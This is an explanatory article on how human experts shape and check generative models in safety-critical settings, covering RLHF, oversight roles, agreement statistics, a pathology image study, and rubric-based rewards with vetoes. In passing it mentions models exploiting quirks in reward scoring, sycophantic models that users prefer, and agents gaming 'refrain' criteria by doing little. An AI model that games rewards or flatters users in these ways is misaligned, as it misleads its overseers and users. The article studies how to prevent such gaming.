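# Human experts in the training and deployment of generative models for safety-critical work

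## What it means to have a human expert in the loop

A generative model is a computer program that produces new material, such as text, images, code or a series of actions on a computer, by following patterns learned from a very large number of examples. Doctors use these models to draft reports, and programmers let them write and run code. Most of the models' errors do little harm, but a few could injure a patient or wipe out a database. The standard remedy is to put a qualified person somewhere in the process, a "human in the loop". Ozturk and Hartzel (2026), in *Beyond the Principle*, call this the near-universal response to the risks of generative AI, but report that organisations struggle to put it into practice.

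The phrase "human expert in the loop" covers jobs with little in common. A radiologist who signs a report before it enters the patient's file is in the loop. So is a chemist who grades a model's answers for its developer, months before anyone uses the model. On a loose reading, the phrase also covers an engineer who watches a screen and may never intervene. Whether any of them makes the result safer depends on details that the phrase leaves out.

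### How a person's judgement gets into a model

Training begins with an automatic procedure that runs through a huge amount of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model is good at predicting the next word. The resulting model writes fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with answers that experts wrote.

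Experts write slowly, though, and for many tasks nobody can state in advance what a good answer consists of, even if most people in the field would know one when they saw it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on that ability to recognise a good answer. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a rater, an expert whose judgements serve to train or evaluate the model, picks the better one. After many thousands of such verdicts the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. The usual assumption ties the numbers to the verdicts like this:

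probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the two scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of winning, and if A leads by two points, it should win about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded verdicts as closely as possible. In the last stage, the generative model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the generative model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting point limits how far the model can exploit quirks in the scoring. No person reads most of these answers, and the raters influence them only through the reward model's estimate of what the raters would have preferred.

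According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading laboratories use RLHF, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how the field has since grown from it into a broader set of methods called post-training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that RLHF changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate layer to detach. It lists the common picture of a neutral model with a polite filter bolted on as one of the six misconceptions. Developers do also add external filters, which they can remove without retraining. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that further fine-tuning can undo RLHF's safety training fairly easily.

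### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the vocabulary for human supervision of a running system comes from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classified robotic weapons by how much humans are involved in their actions. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks them without human input. The terms apply to other machines with little change.

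*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation and machine learning as well as weapons. In aviation the operator is there to prevent harm, and in machine learning people supply data for training. A programmer who supervises an AI agent (a model that carries out many steps by itself) can have all these duties at once, in addition to their own work.

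Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that having a person "in the loop" differs in kind from having one "on the loop", and they distinguish the two by what happens when the person does nothing. A person in the loop is an approval gate, because the decision can't take effect without their signature. With a person on the loop, the system waits, say, ten seconds for a veto and then acts. An older, influential scale of automation puts these arrangements at adjacent levels, as though one were only slightly more automatic, but the difference is large for safety. A reviewer, meaning an expert who checks outputs or proposed actions while the model is in use, will sometimes be asleep or busy with another case. Work then piles up at an approval gate, whereas the hazard goes through if the reviewer has only stop authority, the power to interrupt.

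One person can have several oversight roles in the same machine. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks for confirmation before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. Someone can still set the trigger distances for braking beforehand and revise them later, which Baum and Laux count as an anticipatory way of being on the loop. Another variant is periodic review, in which a person reads the logs each week and corrects the system's future behavior, but too late to change decisions already made. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that periodic review will spread because it lets one person cover far more activity.

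Neither requiring a person's approval nor letting them override the system guarantees much by itself. A military analyst quoted by Human Rights Watch said that the operator of a US system that shoots down incoming rockets has half a second to veto it, and that few are willing to challenge its decisions. Human Rights Watch counts weapons with so little supervision as effectively out of the loop. Approval can also become a formality, since a person who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any is still in the loop by definition. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better, and they read the demand for effective oversight in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act the same way.

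Nearly all the practitioners quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treat "in the loop" as today's default, and many seem to expect a shift to "on the loop". One, talking about the energy industry, wanted to build up confidence first and then "incrementally release the human". Statistically, though, a run of good results can justify rather little confidence that rare failures won't occur.

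### The training loop and the deployment loop

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's role in a system that is in use. A chemist who grades answers for a model's developer is part of the training loop instead. Expert judgement there changes the model, which slightly changes a great many later outputs, whereas a judgement in the deployment loop changes one outcome.

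In training, a pathologist might compare two draft findings and mark the better one. That verdict becomes one of thousands used to train the model, and no patient's report changes that day. In deployment, the pathologist might instead correct a draft before it goes into the record. That patient gets the right report, but the model is unchanged and can make the same mistake tomorrow. The expert's own errors also have different effects. A careless approval in deployment harms one case, whereas a careless verdict in training usually has little effect among so many others. But if the raters share a misconception, the model may pass it on to every user.

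Companies can join the loops by training on users' approvals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve quickly, and if the developer counts quick approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next review even shallower. Evidence supports the separate steps, such as users' preference for agreeable models, but the full cycle has not yet been observed.

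### What makes an objective safety-critical

Most requirements that developers set for a model can be met on average, so an occasional dull summary is acceptable if the others are good. A safety-critical objective is a requirement that can't be met this way. Violations are rare, the harm from one is severe, and the two mistakes that a check can make have very unequal consequences. A missed hazard is a harmful output that the check lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless output that it stops or sends to a person.

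Suppose a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. An output is then worth stopping if the chance that it is harmful exceeds 1 in 1,001. A sensible check will therefore stop many harmless outputs, possibly hundreds for each harmful one, and somebody has to look at them all. Accuracy is a useless score for such a check, because if one output in 1,000 is harmful, a check that never stops anything is 99.9% accurate.

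Rarity also explains how a model that people prefer on average can fail the objective. For example, a hospital pharmacy might have to choose between two models to answer staff questions about doses. Model A is terse and gives a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers. Model B explains its answers better but gives a dangerous dose once in 1,000. Raters compare the two on the same questions. When both answers are safe, they prefer B's 70% of the time, and we generously assume that they always spot and reject a dangerous one.

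B still wins 69.9% of all comparisons. A tenfold difference in danger changes the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Over 100,000 questions, B gives about 100 dangerous answers to A's 10, and wins roughly 40,000 more comparisons than it loses. B is therefore the worse choice if one dangerous dose does more than about 440 times as much harm as one nicer explanation does good, and an overdose clearly does. The comparisons can't show this because each one records only which answer won, so a lethal dose and a clumsy sentence each count as one loss for B.

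Small studies are worse because B may never produce a dangerous answer for the raters to reject. In a trial with 500 comparisons, the chance of this is 61%. People also do not reliably prefer the safer answer when they see it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted sycophantic models, which validated them more often than human judges of the same situations did.

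### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Ozturk and Hartzel treat the human in the loop as a way of distributing decision rights, accountability and points of intervention. They found recurring patterns across eight organisations. In some workflows, the end user verifies a recommendation. In others, people do the core work and the AI contributes at set checkpoints. In a third group, the AI runs a sequence of steps while people supervise at gates and handle exceptions. They argue that a uniform rule fails across these workflows because tasks differ.

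To compare ways of putting human experts in the loop, we need to know who is asked, what they see, what they may do, what their answer changes, and which cases they never see. A protocol is a procedure that settles these questions in advance. The table applies the questions to two invented but ordinary protocols, one for a model that drafts radiology reports and one for an agent that writes and runs code.

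| Question | Radiology report | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asked? | The radiologist on duty | The developer who gave the agent its task |
| What do they see? | The scan, the patient's history and the model's draft | The proposed command and the agent's short explanation of it |
| What may they do? | Edit, reject or sign | Allow once, always allow, or refuse |
| What does their answer change? | This patient's report, and the model only if the vendor trains on the edits | Whether this command runs and, after "always allow", whether similar ones run unasked |
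| Which cases do they never see? | Scans that the software files as normal by itself, if the hospital permits that | Commands on the pre-approved list, and whatever an approved command sets off |

The radiologist and the developer both approve a machine's output, and both could be advertised as "in the loop". The radiologist is in the better position because she looks at the scan itself and could in principle reach the diagnosis without the draft. Baum and Laux use a test of this kind to distinguish people who work alongside a machine from people who think through it, like a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only in an augmented-reality overlay. The developer is more like the surgeon, since much of what he knows about the command comes from the agent that proposed it. He also wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should give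 it, a rule that most people who use coding agents on their own projects routinely break.

The last row of the table usually gets too little attention. Even a careful reviewer can't catch errors in cases she never sees. If the software files 60% of scans as normal and the radiologist catches every error in the remaining 40%, her record is perfect, but the hospital still doesn't know how many tumours are in the scans she didn't see. The referral rule, which determines which cases the model sends to a person, is as much a part of the safety measure as the person is.

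### Measuring whether experts agree

"Who is asked" would hardly matter if all experts gave the same answer. Often they do not, and the common measure of how far they agree is Cohen's kappa. It corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a real case in which two veterinary specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs. A severe abnormality meant the dog should not breed.

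| | Examiner 2: breed | Examiner 2: do not breed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner 1: breed | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Examiner 1: do not breed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 7 | 60 |

The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88.3%. The agreement expected by chance is 85.8%, found by multiplying the two examiners' rates for each verdict and adding the results (58/60 × 53/60 for "breed" plus 2/60 × 7/60 for "do not breed"). Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858), or 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval that extends below zero. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data to make the two verdicts about equally common, without changing the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

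Some statisticians consider this a fault in kappa. Two experts may agree on "fine" nearly every time because nearly everything is fine, and as *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains, kappa gives them no credit for being right about it. An adjusted version of the measure comes to 0.77 for both the real and the rearranged data. For a safety-critical objective, the adjustment hides the important disagreement, which is over the rare verdict. Based on the left eye, at least one examiner wanted to exclude each of eight dogs, but both wanted to exclude only one of them. The agreement index for the rare verdict is 2 × 1 / (2 × 1 + 6 + 1), or 22%, against 94% for the common one. When the rare verdict is "this could kill someone", the index for that verdict is the more useful number. Even high agreement would not show that the experts were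 right, since two people with the same training can miss the same things.

### What a clean record proves

If experts check n outputs and find no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and outputs fail independently, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the largest rate still reasonably compatible with finding no failures. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this exact bound for medical trials. Once n is above about 30, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

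If an expert finds no failures in 300 outputs, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. That is not enough to distinguish the pharmacy's two models, whose failure rates were 0.1% and 0.01%. Supporting a claim of fewer than one dangerous answer in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials, or 2,500 hours of expert time at five minutes per trial. An energy company that "releases the human" after a few hundred faultless approvals does not have enough data to justify that decision, at least where one failure in a thousand would be too many.

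The 3/n figure is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, warns that reading it as a frequency can make side effects nobody observed look more common than they are. The guide also applies the rule to subgroups, where the limit is higher because there are fewer cases. If 3,000 answers about doses contain no errors, the upper limit on the overall error rate is 0.1%, but if only 150 of those answers concerned children, the limit for children is 2%.

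The bound also depends on whether the checkers would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* treats how thoroughly harms were detected as the first question to ask about any report of zero harms. If reviewers catch only half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 6/n. Testing 3,000 lightly reworded copies of the same question is also much closer to running one trial than 3,000.

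## Expert verdicts as a training signal

Developers can use experts' verdicts on a model's outputs to measure how often it fails. They can also use the verdicts to train the model by converting them into a loss, a number that training minimizes. The conversion depends on what the expert provides, and some kinds of verdict leave out information needed for a safety-critical objective.

### Four kinds of feedback

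Suppose a parent asks a model how much of a liquid painkiller to give a small child, and a pharmacist is helping to train the model. Writing the answer herself, as a demonstration, is the most laborious way she can help. Training adds up −ln(probability) over all the words of her answer, using the probability the model gave each word, and adjusts the parameters to lower the total. Her answer specifies every word, so it provides a lot of information. But it shows the model only what a good answer looks like and teaches it nothing about the bad answers it tends to give. The loss also gives every word equal weight, whether the word is part of the dose or the greeting.

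An expert can correct an answer the model has drafted, for example by changing "10 ml" to "5 ml". This is faster than writing an answer from scratch when the draft is nearly right, and it shows exactly where the model went wrong. The expert still has to know the right dose, and will probably leave mediocre sentences unchanged. A developer can train on the corrected text as a demonstration, or use it as the preferred answer in a comparison with the draft.

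A comparison asks less of her, since she only has to say which of two answers is better. The usual loss comes from the formula that ties a rater's preferences to the reward model's scores, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer))]

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two, so training adjusts the reward model most on the pairs it gets wrong. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 points to every answer would not change the loss. Comparisons therefore can't establish whether either answer is safe to give, since one dose is still marked as preferred when both are dangerous.

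With accept-or-reject labels, a pharmacist decides whether each answer is good enough, and the developer records a 1 or a 0. The reward model learns to predict this label, for instance by minimising (label − prediction)². Labels are quick to give, but the pharmacist has to apply the same standard to thousands of answers. A strict rater and a lenient one can always agree on which of two answers is better and still disagree on many labels. A rejection also doesn't show what was wrong with the answer unless the pharmacist marks it against a rubric.

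### Where preference learning came from

Comparisons first became prominent as a way to train software agents. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies a reward, such as the score in a game. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, replaced that reward with the choices of a person who looked at two short stretches of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. The person did not need to understand the algorithm. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey of such methods, people had to judge as little as 1% of what the agent did. This was partly because Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models to predict the person's choices and asked only about the pairs on which the predictions differed most. This method is sensible, but it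 can miss mistakes that the models share, because their predictions then match and the person is not asked about those pairs.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to text, with raters from a labelling company. They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who trained it. A good result shows that the model has learned to satisfy those raters, but their verdicts may not capture what anyone cares about, and training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how they judge.

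Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used demonstrations and then comparisons to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They built the reward model from the model trained on demonstrations, replacing its last layer, which outputs words, with one that outputs a single score. When they trained for longer on the demonstrations, the model got worse at predicting new demonstrations, yet raters liked its answers better, so imitating experts and satisfying them are somewhat different goals. They also found that comparisons from one labelling task were so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted if they shuffled the comparisons from all tasks together. The 36 comparisons an expert produces by ranking nine answers are therefore far less evidence than 36 separate verdicts.

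### A pathologist and 3,936 synthetic cells

The clearest worked example of expert labels in a medical setting is *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback* (Sun, Goldgof and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted to generate artificial images of bone-marrow cells, which hospitals could share more freely than real ones and use to train other software. They first trained a diffusion model on 2,048 real images, 128 for each of 16 cell types. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at a time. The trained model could then generate a new image of any requested cell type.

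Many of the generated images looked convincing to a layperson but wrong to a pathologist. One mature red blood cell was not red enough, and a neutrophil (a common white blood cell) had a nucleus without the expected band or lobes. Standard image-quality scores did not reflect such errors.

An expert pathologist therefore inspected 3,936 synthetic images against seven criteria:

- cell size
- shape and size of the nucleus
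- ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm, the material around it
- colour and consistency of the cytoplasm
- pattern of the chromatin, the DNA and protein inside the nucleus
- inclusions
- granules

If an image violated any criterion, the pathologist marked it as implausible. To save time, Sun and colleagues recorded only this label, not which criteria the image had failed. The model therefore received the same information about an image with one slightly pale granule as about an image that failed every criterion.

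Sun and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict the label from the image and the requested cell type, minimising the squared difference between prediction and label. Part of the training data required no expert time. They took real images, assigned each a cell type at random, and labelled it implausible if the type was wrong. With 16 types, a random choice is wrong 15 times out of 16. These examples trained the reward model to rate even a realistic cell as implausible if it was not the type requested.

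In the last step, they fine-tuned the diffusion model with a reward-weighted loss:

loss = average over synthetic images of [−weight × ln p(image)] + β × average over real images of [−ln p(image)]

p(image) is the probability that the model produces the image when asked for that cell type, and the reward model sets the weight. Training makes highly weighted images more likely. The real images keep the model's output close to actual cells, and β determines how closely.

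### What improved

A hematopathologist, a specialist in diseases of the blood, judged 400 images the model generated before this fine-tuning and 400 it generated afterwards, with 25 of each cell type in each set. The share judged plausible rose from 21% to 75%. Every cell type improved, but basophils went from 4 plausible images out of 25 to all 25, while monocytes went only from 3 to 10. Even 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11%, by the bound for clean records.

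Sun and colleagues also tried automatic feedback to find out whether a human was necessary. A program that had learned to recognise the 16 cell types steered the diffusion model toward images it could identify. They then trained a new classifier on each set of synthetic images and tested it on 512 real images that none of the models had seen. The table gives each classifier's F1 score, which combines how many cells of each type it finds with how often it is right when it names that type.

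| What the classifier learned from | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images, no feedback | 60.3 |
| Synthetic images, automatic feedback | 63.5 |
| Synthetic images, pathologist's labels only | 71.8 |
| Synthetic images, pathologist's labels plus mislabelled real images | 75.8 |
| Real images | 79.0 |

The full method closed about 83% of the gap between unimproved synthetic images and real ones, while automatic feedback closed 17%. This result is better evidence than the plausibility ratings because it relies on real test images whose cell types several hematopathologists had agreed on, not on anyone's opinion of the synthetic images. The four-point difference between the two versions with the pathologist's labels is less certain, since chance alone can move a score by about two points on a test of this size. The pathologist's feedback also increased the diversity of the images on both measures,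 while automatic feedback reduced it on one.

The automatic baseline was weak, however. It used only the cell types, so it could not penalise a misshapen nucleus if the cell's type was still identifiable. It also influenced training by a different method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback's source.

When Sun and colleagues repeated the classifier test with 0, 10, 50 and 100% of the labels, scores rose with each increase. The first 10%, about 394 labels, made a large difference. The researchers also had the pathologist sort neutrophils into band and segmented forms, which had the same label in the original data although an excess of band cells can indicate an acute infection. After fine-tuning, the model could generate either form on request. An expert can therefore add a distinction that the training data lacked, as well as enforce those it already contains.

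### What the ratings can't establish

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the person who rated the final images was manually doing the same task as the reward model, so a better rating means that the generative model learned the pathologist's preferences. They do not report whether the rater had also labelled the training images, or whether the rater knew which model produced each image. The warning from Ziegler and colleagues applies if the same person labelled the training images and rated the final ones.

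The study does not show whether the images improve patient safety, because no one used them, or the classifiers trained on them, to make a diagnosis. Sun and colleagues also chose slides of normal-looking cells, so the study provides no evidence about the malignant cells that a haematologist would most want to detect.

The reward model also had plenty of bad examples, because the pathologist rejected 2,452 of the 3,936 images. If only one image in 1,000 had contained a serious error, the pathologist would have found about four in a set that size, and a method that learns well from thousands of rejections may learn almost nothing from so few.

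The starting point of 21% is also puzzling. According to the study's breakdown of the labels, the pathologist had accepted 1,484 of the 3,936 training images, or 38%. Both figures describe the model before it received any feedback. The mix of cell types doesn't explain the difference, because weighting all 16 types equally still gives 37%. At that rate, the rater should have accepted about 149 of the 400 images in the final test but accepted only 84, a shortfall far too large to be chance. For myelocytes, an immature white blood cell, the accepted share was 51% in the training images and 8% in the final test. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains the discrepancy.

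Perhaps a different pathologist did the final rating, or the same one had become stricter. In that case the improvement is real, and the final figure would have been above 75% by the first standard. But if the rater was harsh only on the old images, because they looked poor beside the new ones or because the rater knew where they came from, the improvement is exaggerated. Mixing previously labelled images into the final test without identifying them would have distinguished these explanations with little extra work.

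### Filtering by acceptance

Experts can also influence a model without any reward model. The developer generates many samples, keeps those the expert accepts, and discards the rest. If the model produces a sample x with probability p(x) and the expert accepts it with probability a(x), the accepted samples follow this distribution:

accepted(x) = p(x) × a(x) / Z

Z is the overall share of samples that the expert accepts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 20% of the samples are good, and the expert accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. She correctly accepts 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% of all samples and wrongly accepts 0.80 × 0.10 = 8%. Z is therefore 26%, and 18/26, or 69%, of the accepted samples are good.

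Before review, the odds that a sample was good were 1 to 4. The expert is nine times as likely to accept a good sample as a bad one, so the odds for an accepted sample are 9 to 4. If a second expert with the same error rates also accepted it, the odds would rise to 81 to 4, or a 95% chance that it is good, but only if the two experts make mistakes independently. If they made the same mistakes, the second verdict would add nothing.

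Filtering can make a hazard more common if the expert can't detect it. Suppose one sample in 1,000 contains such a flaw, and she accepts these samples as readily as good ones. Because she rejects most of the others, the flaw appears in about one accepted sample in 290. The accepted set is much better overall, but the flaw is more than three times as common in it as in the original set.

In reward-weighted fine-tuning, if we set aside the real images and assume that the generative model can fit any distribution, the loss is smallest when the model produces each image in proportion to p(image) × weight. The same distribution would result if an expert accepted each image with a probability equal to its weight. Sun and colleagues define the label as 1 for an implausible image, train the reward model to predict that label, and use the prediction directly as the weight. Taken literally, their equations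 reward the generative model for drawing implausible cells.

Weights of 0.8 for plausible images and 0.2 for implausible ones would raise the plausible share from the original 38% to 71%. Swapping the weights would lower it to 13%. The reported rise to 75% strongly suggests that the actual program gave plausible images more weight. The appendix supports this, since Sun and colleagues describe the reward model as predicting whether a pathologist would find the image plausible, and their pseudocode multiplies the loss by that score. Most likely, the main text defines the label backwards or omits a step that subtracts the prediction from 1. Anyone who implements the method from the main text alone should check the direction of the label first.

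In *Human-Machine Collaboration on Generative Meta-Learning*, Unni and Kaski (2026) use the same filtering formula to study an expert who helps a model prepare for conditions missing from its training data. They assume that the generator can already produce everything the new conditions require. Filtering requires this assumption because if p(x) is zero, x will never appear, however strongly the expert would approve of it.

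Their analysis also implies that the best generator is not always the most accurate one. Suppose a machine's springs have a stiffness of about 10, but the expert believes it is about 8 and accepts samples accordingly. In the simplest case, where all the distributions are bell curves, the accepted samples from a generator centred on 10 would be too soft. If the real stiffness has a variance of 2 and the expert's belief has a variance of 4, the generator should be centred on 12, so that her bias pulls the result back to 10. But to calculate this correction, the developer has to know both the real distribution and the expert's bias, and would then have less need to ask her.

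Unni and Kaski tested an algorithm based on these ideas on a simulated oscillator, with a simulated expert who gave the right verdict 10, 50 or 90% of the time. The system's prediction error remained high at 10 and 50% and dropped below 0.06 at 90%. They interpret this as a threshold of reliability, but three settings are too few to locate one. The simulated expert's mistakes were independent of one another, whereas real experts tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases.

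### Clinicians' judgement in more recent systems

Many recent systems skip the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the generative model directly on comparisons. It scores each answer as a constant times ln(its probability under the current model / its probability under the starting model) and uses these scores in the Bradley-Terry loss. The model therefore learns to make preferred answers more likely than before and rejected answers less likely.

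A comparison of two whole reports does not show which words made one of them better. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) examines this problem in models that read medical images and write about them. DPO placed little of the reward on medical phrases. When the preferred answers were reference texts, the models learned to imitate their style, and got better at telling preferred from rejected answers without getting better at medicine. The paper proposes limiting the reward to the words that differ between the two answers, and contrasting the original image with a corrupted copy so that the model has to use the image. This method beat DPO by 5.3 and 4.7 points on average across two models. The result makes corrections look attractive as a training signal, because if a radiologist changes only "left" to "right", there is no difference in style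 for the model to learn.

Clinicians' verdicts are expensive, so some developers replace them with automated scores. *CRAFT* (2026) fine-tunes a medical image generator with a "clinical reward" from a fixed vision-language model, which processes both images and text. This is quick, but the reward never penalises errors that the vision-language model can't recognise.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Approved*, tried a compromise for photographs of 20 skin diseases. A dermatologist designed a checklist for each disease, covering the location, type, shape, colour and texture of the lesion. GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, then checked the synthetic images against the lists under the supervision of human experts. When GPT-4o compared two images, the one that met more criteria won. Wang and colleagues used the same verdicts for DPO and for a reward-weighted loss like that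 of Sun and colleagues, though here the reward clearly stands for good images.

DPO did better than the reward-weighted method. A classifier trained only on real photographs identified 29.3% of test cases correctly. Adding synthetic images raised this to 33.5% with the reward-weighted method and 38.3% with DPO. A stronger classifier gained less from DPO, rising from 49.9% to 55.0%. The benefit levelled off after about 512 pairs of images. Wang and colleagues suggest that DPO works better with so little feedback because it avoids the errors of a separate reward model.

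Medical experts then judged 200 images from each method. The share of images that met at least three of the five criteria was 18.5% before the feedback, 38.9% with reward weighting and 55.5% with DPO, so almost half of the DPO images still met two or fewer. The experts used the same checklists that had guided the training, so if a checklist omitted an important sign of a disease, the model would not have been trained to show it and the experts would not have checked for it.

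## Rules and rubrics written by experts

GPT-4o applied the checklists that the dermatologist designed for *Doctor Approved*, so the dermatologist did not have to judge every synthetic image. Many developers now have experts write a rubric, a list of criteria, usually weighted, for what an output should and shouldn't contain. A language model, the grader, then checks thousands of outputs against it. This lets each hour of expert time cover more outputs, and outsiders can read the criteria and object to them. But the experts may leave something out, and the grader may misread what they wrote.

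### From cases to scores

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer parents' questions about medicines. The developer first collects questions, including a disproportionate number of difficult and dangerous ones, because criteria will only be written for situations in the collection. Pharmacists then write criteria for each question. "Tells the parent to wait at least four hours between doses" is a better criterion than "Gives safe advice" because the grader can check for it without already knowing what is safe. They also give each criterion a weight, positive for things an answer should do and negative for things it should avoid.

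Next, the pharmacists mark a sample of answers, and the developer compares their verdicts on each criterion with the grader's. Pharmacists sometimes disagree with each other, so a realistic aim is for the grader to agree with a pharmacist about as often as another pharmacist would. Training then works as in RLHF, with the grader's score in place of the reward model's. Afterwards, the pharmacists should read what the trained model writes and revise the criteria, since training tends to expose gaps in them.

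### How a good total hides a dangerous sentence

A parent asks how much liquid paracetamol to give a feverish two-year-old. The table applies a small invented rubric to two invented answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the right single dose for the child's weight and the syrup's strength | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists signs that the child needs a doctor now | +4 | Yes | Yes |
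| Warns against other medicines that contain paracetamol | +4 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to measure the dose with a syringe | +3 | Yes | No |
| Is kind and easy to follow | +2 | Yes | No |
| Suggests another dose after an hour if the fever persists | −6 | Yes | No |
| Total | | 12 | 9 |

Each answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum of 18. Answer A gets 67% and answer B gets 50%, so training would favour A, even though it tells a parent to give a second dose far too soon. Raising the penalty from 6 to 10 would put B ahead by one point. But if the pharmacists later added a sensible criterion worth two points that only A met, A would again score higher.

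A veto criterion prevents this kind of compensation:

score = 0 if the answer violates any veto criterion, and the weighted score otherwise

If the last criterion is a veto, A gets 0 and B still gets 50%.

A published rubric has the same weakness as the invented one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. He needs 780 units of bicarbonate according to a standard formula, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. An answer that recommended all 780 at once, more than five times that amount, would miss the criteria about safe dosing and violate a "pitfall" criterion, but it could still earn credit for the right formula and the patient's data. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, it would get roughly a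 third to a half of the marks, depending on how generous the grader was.

Even a veto barely changes a model's average score if violations are rare, so developers should report the number of vetoes separately or treat safety as a constraint on training.

### Vetoes in a simulated emergency department

*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) simulates an emergency department in which AI agents look up records, order drugs and arrange transfers. Its 195 tasks have 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, and failing any of the 515 safety-critical ones sets the score for the whole task to zero. Models routinely met 10 of 11 criteria but still scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6 failed at least one safety-critical criterion in 27.5% of runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 34.0%.

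Under such a rule, a good answer gets zero if the grader wrongly flags a violation, and the veto does nothing if the grader misses one. Dent therefore prefers criteria that ordinary software can check against the log of the agent's actions, such as whether the agent ordered a blood thinner. To test the language-model grader, Dent wrote software checks for 44 of the criteria that the grader had been judging. The two methods agreed 76.1% of the time. In 73% of the disagreements, the grader had passed the agent based on actions that do not appear in the log.

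Dent also warns against using the benchmark as a training reward without further work. In a small pilot, agents met 92.9% of the criteria that asked them to refrain from something. An agent can meet many such criteria by doing very little, which is harmless in a test but should not be rewarded in training. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) addresses this problem in an image generator. A violation cancels any positive reward the image would have earned, but avoiding the violation earns nothing.

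### From Sparrow to rule-based rewards

DeepMind tried written rules on a chatbot called Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how the researchers broke the general goals for a conversation into detailed rules, so that raters could judge one rule at a time. When people tried to make Sparrow break the rules, it still did so 8% of the time. The researchers wanted experts and the public to help find and improve the rules in future.

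*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) traces the use of written criteria as rewards to Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), in which a model judged answers for harmlessness using the same set of principles for every task. This method needs far fewer human judgments, but general principles don't include the specific facts a grader needs, such as how long to wait between doses of paracetamol.

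OpenAI's rules were more specific. One example in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) concerns requests that the model should refuse. A short apology with a statement that the model can't help gets 7 points, minus one for each undesirable quality, such as a judgemental tone. A refusal that contains disallowed content gets 1 point, whatever its other merits. The researchers used rankings of this kind to fit a safety score, which they combined with a reward model for helpfulness.

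### HealthBench and the doctors who wrote it

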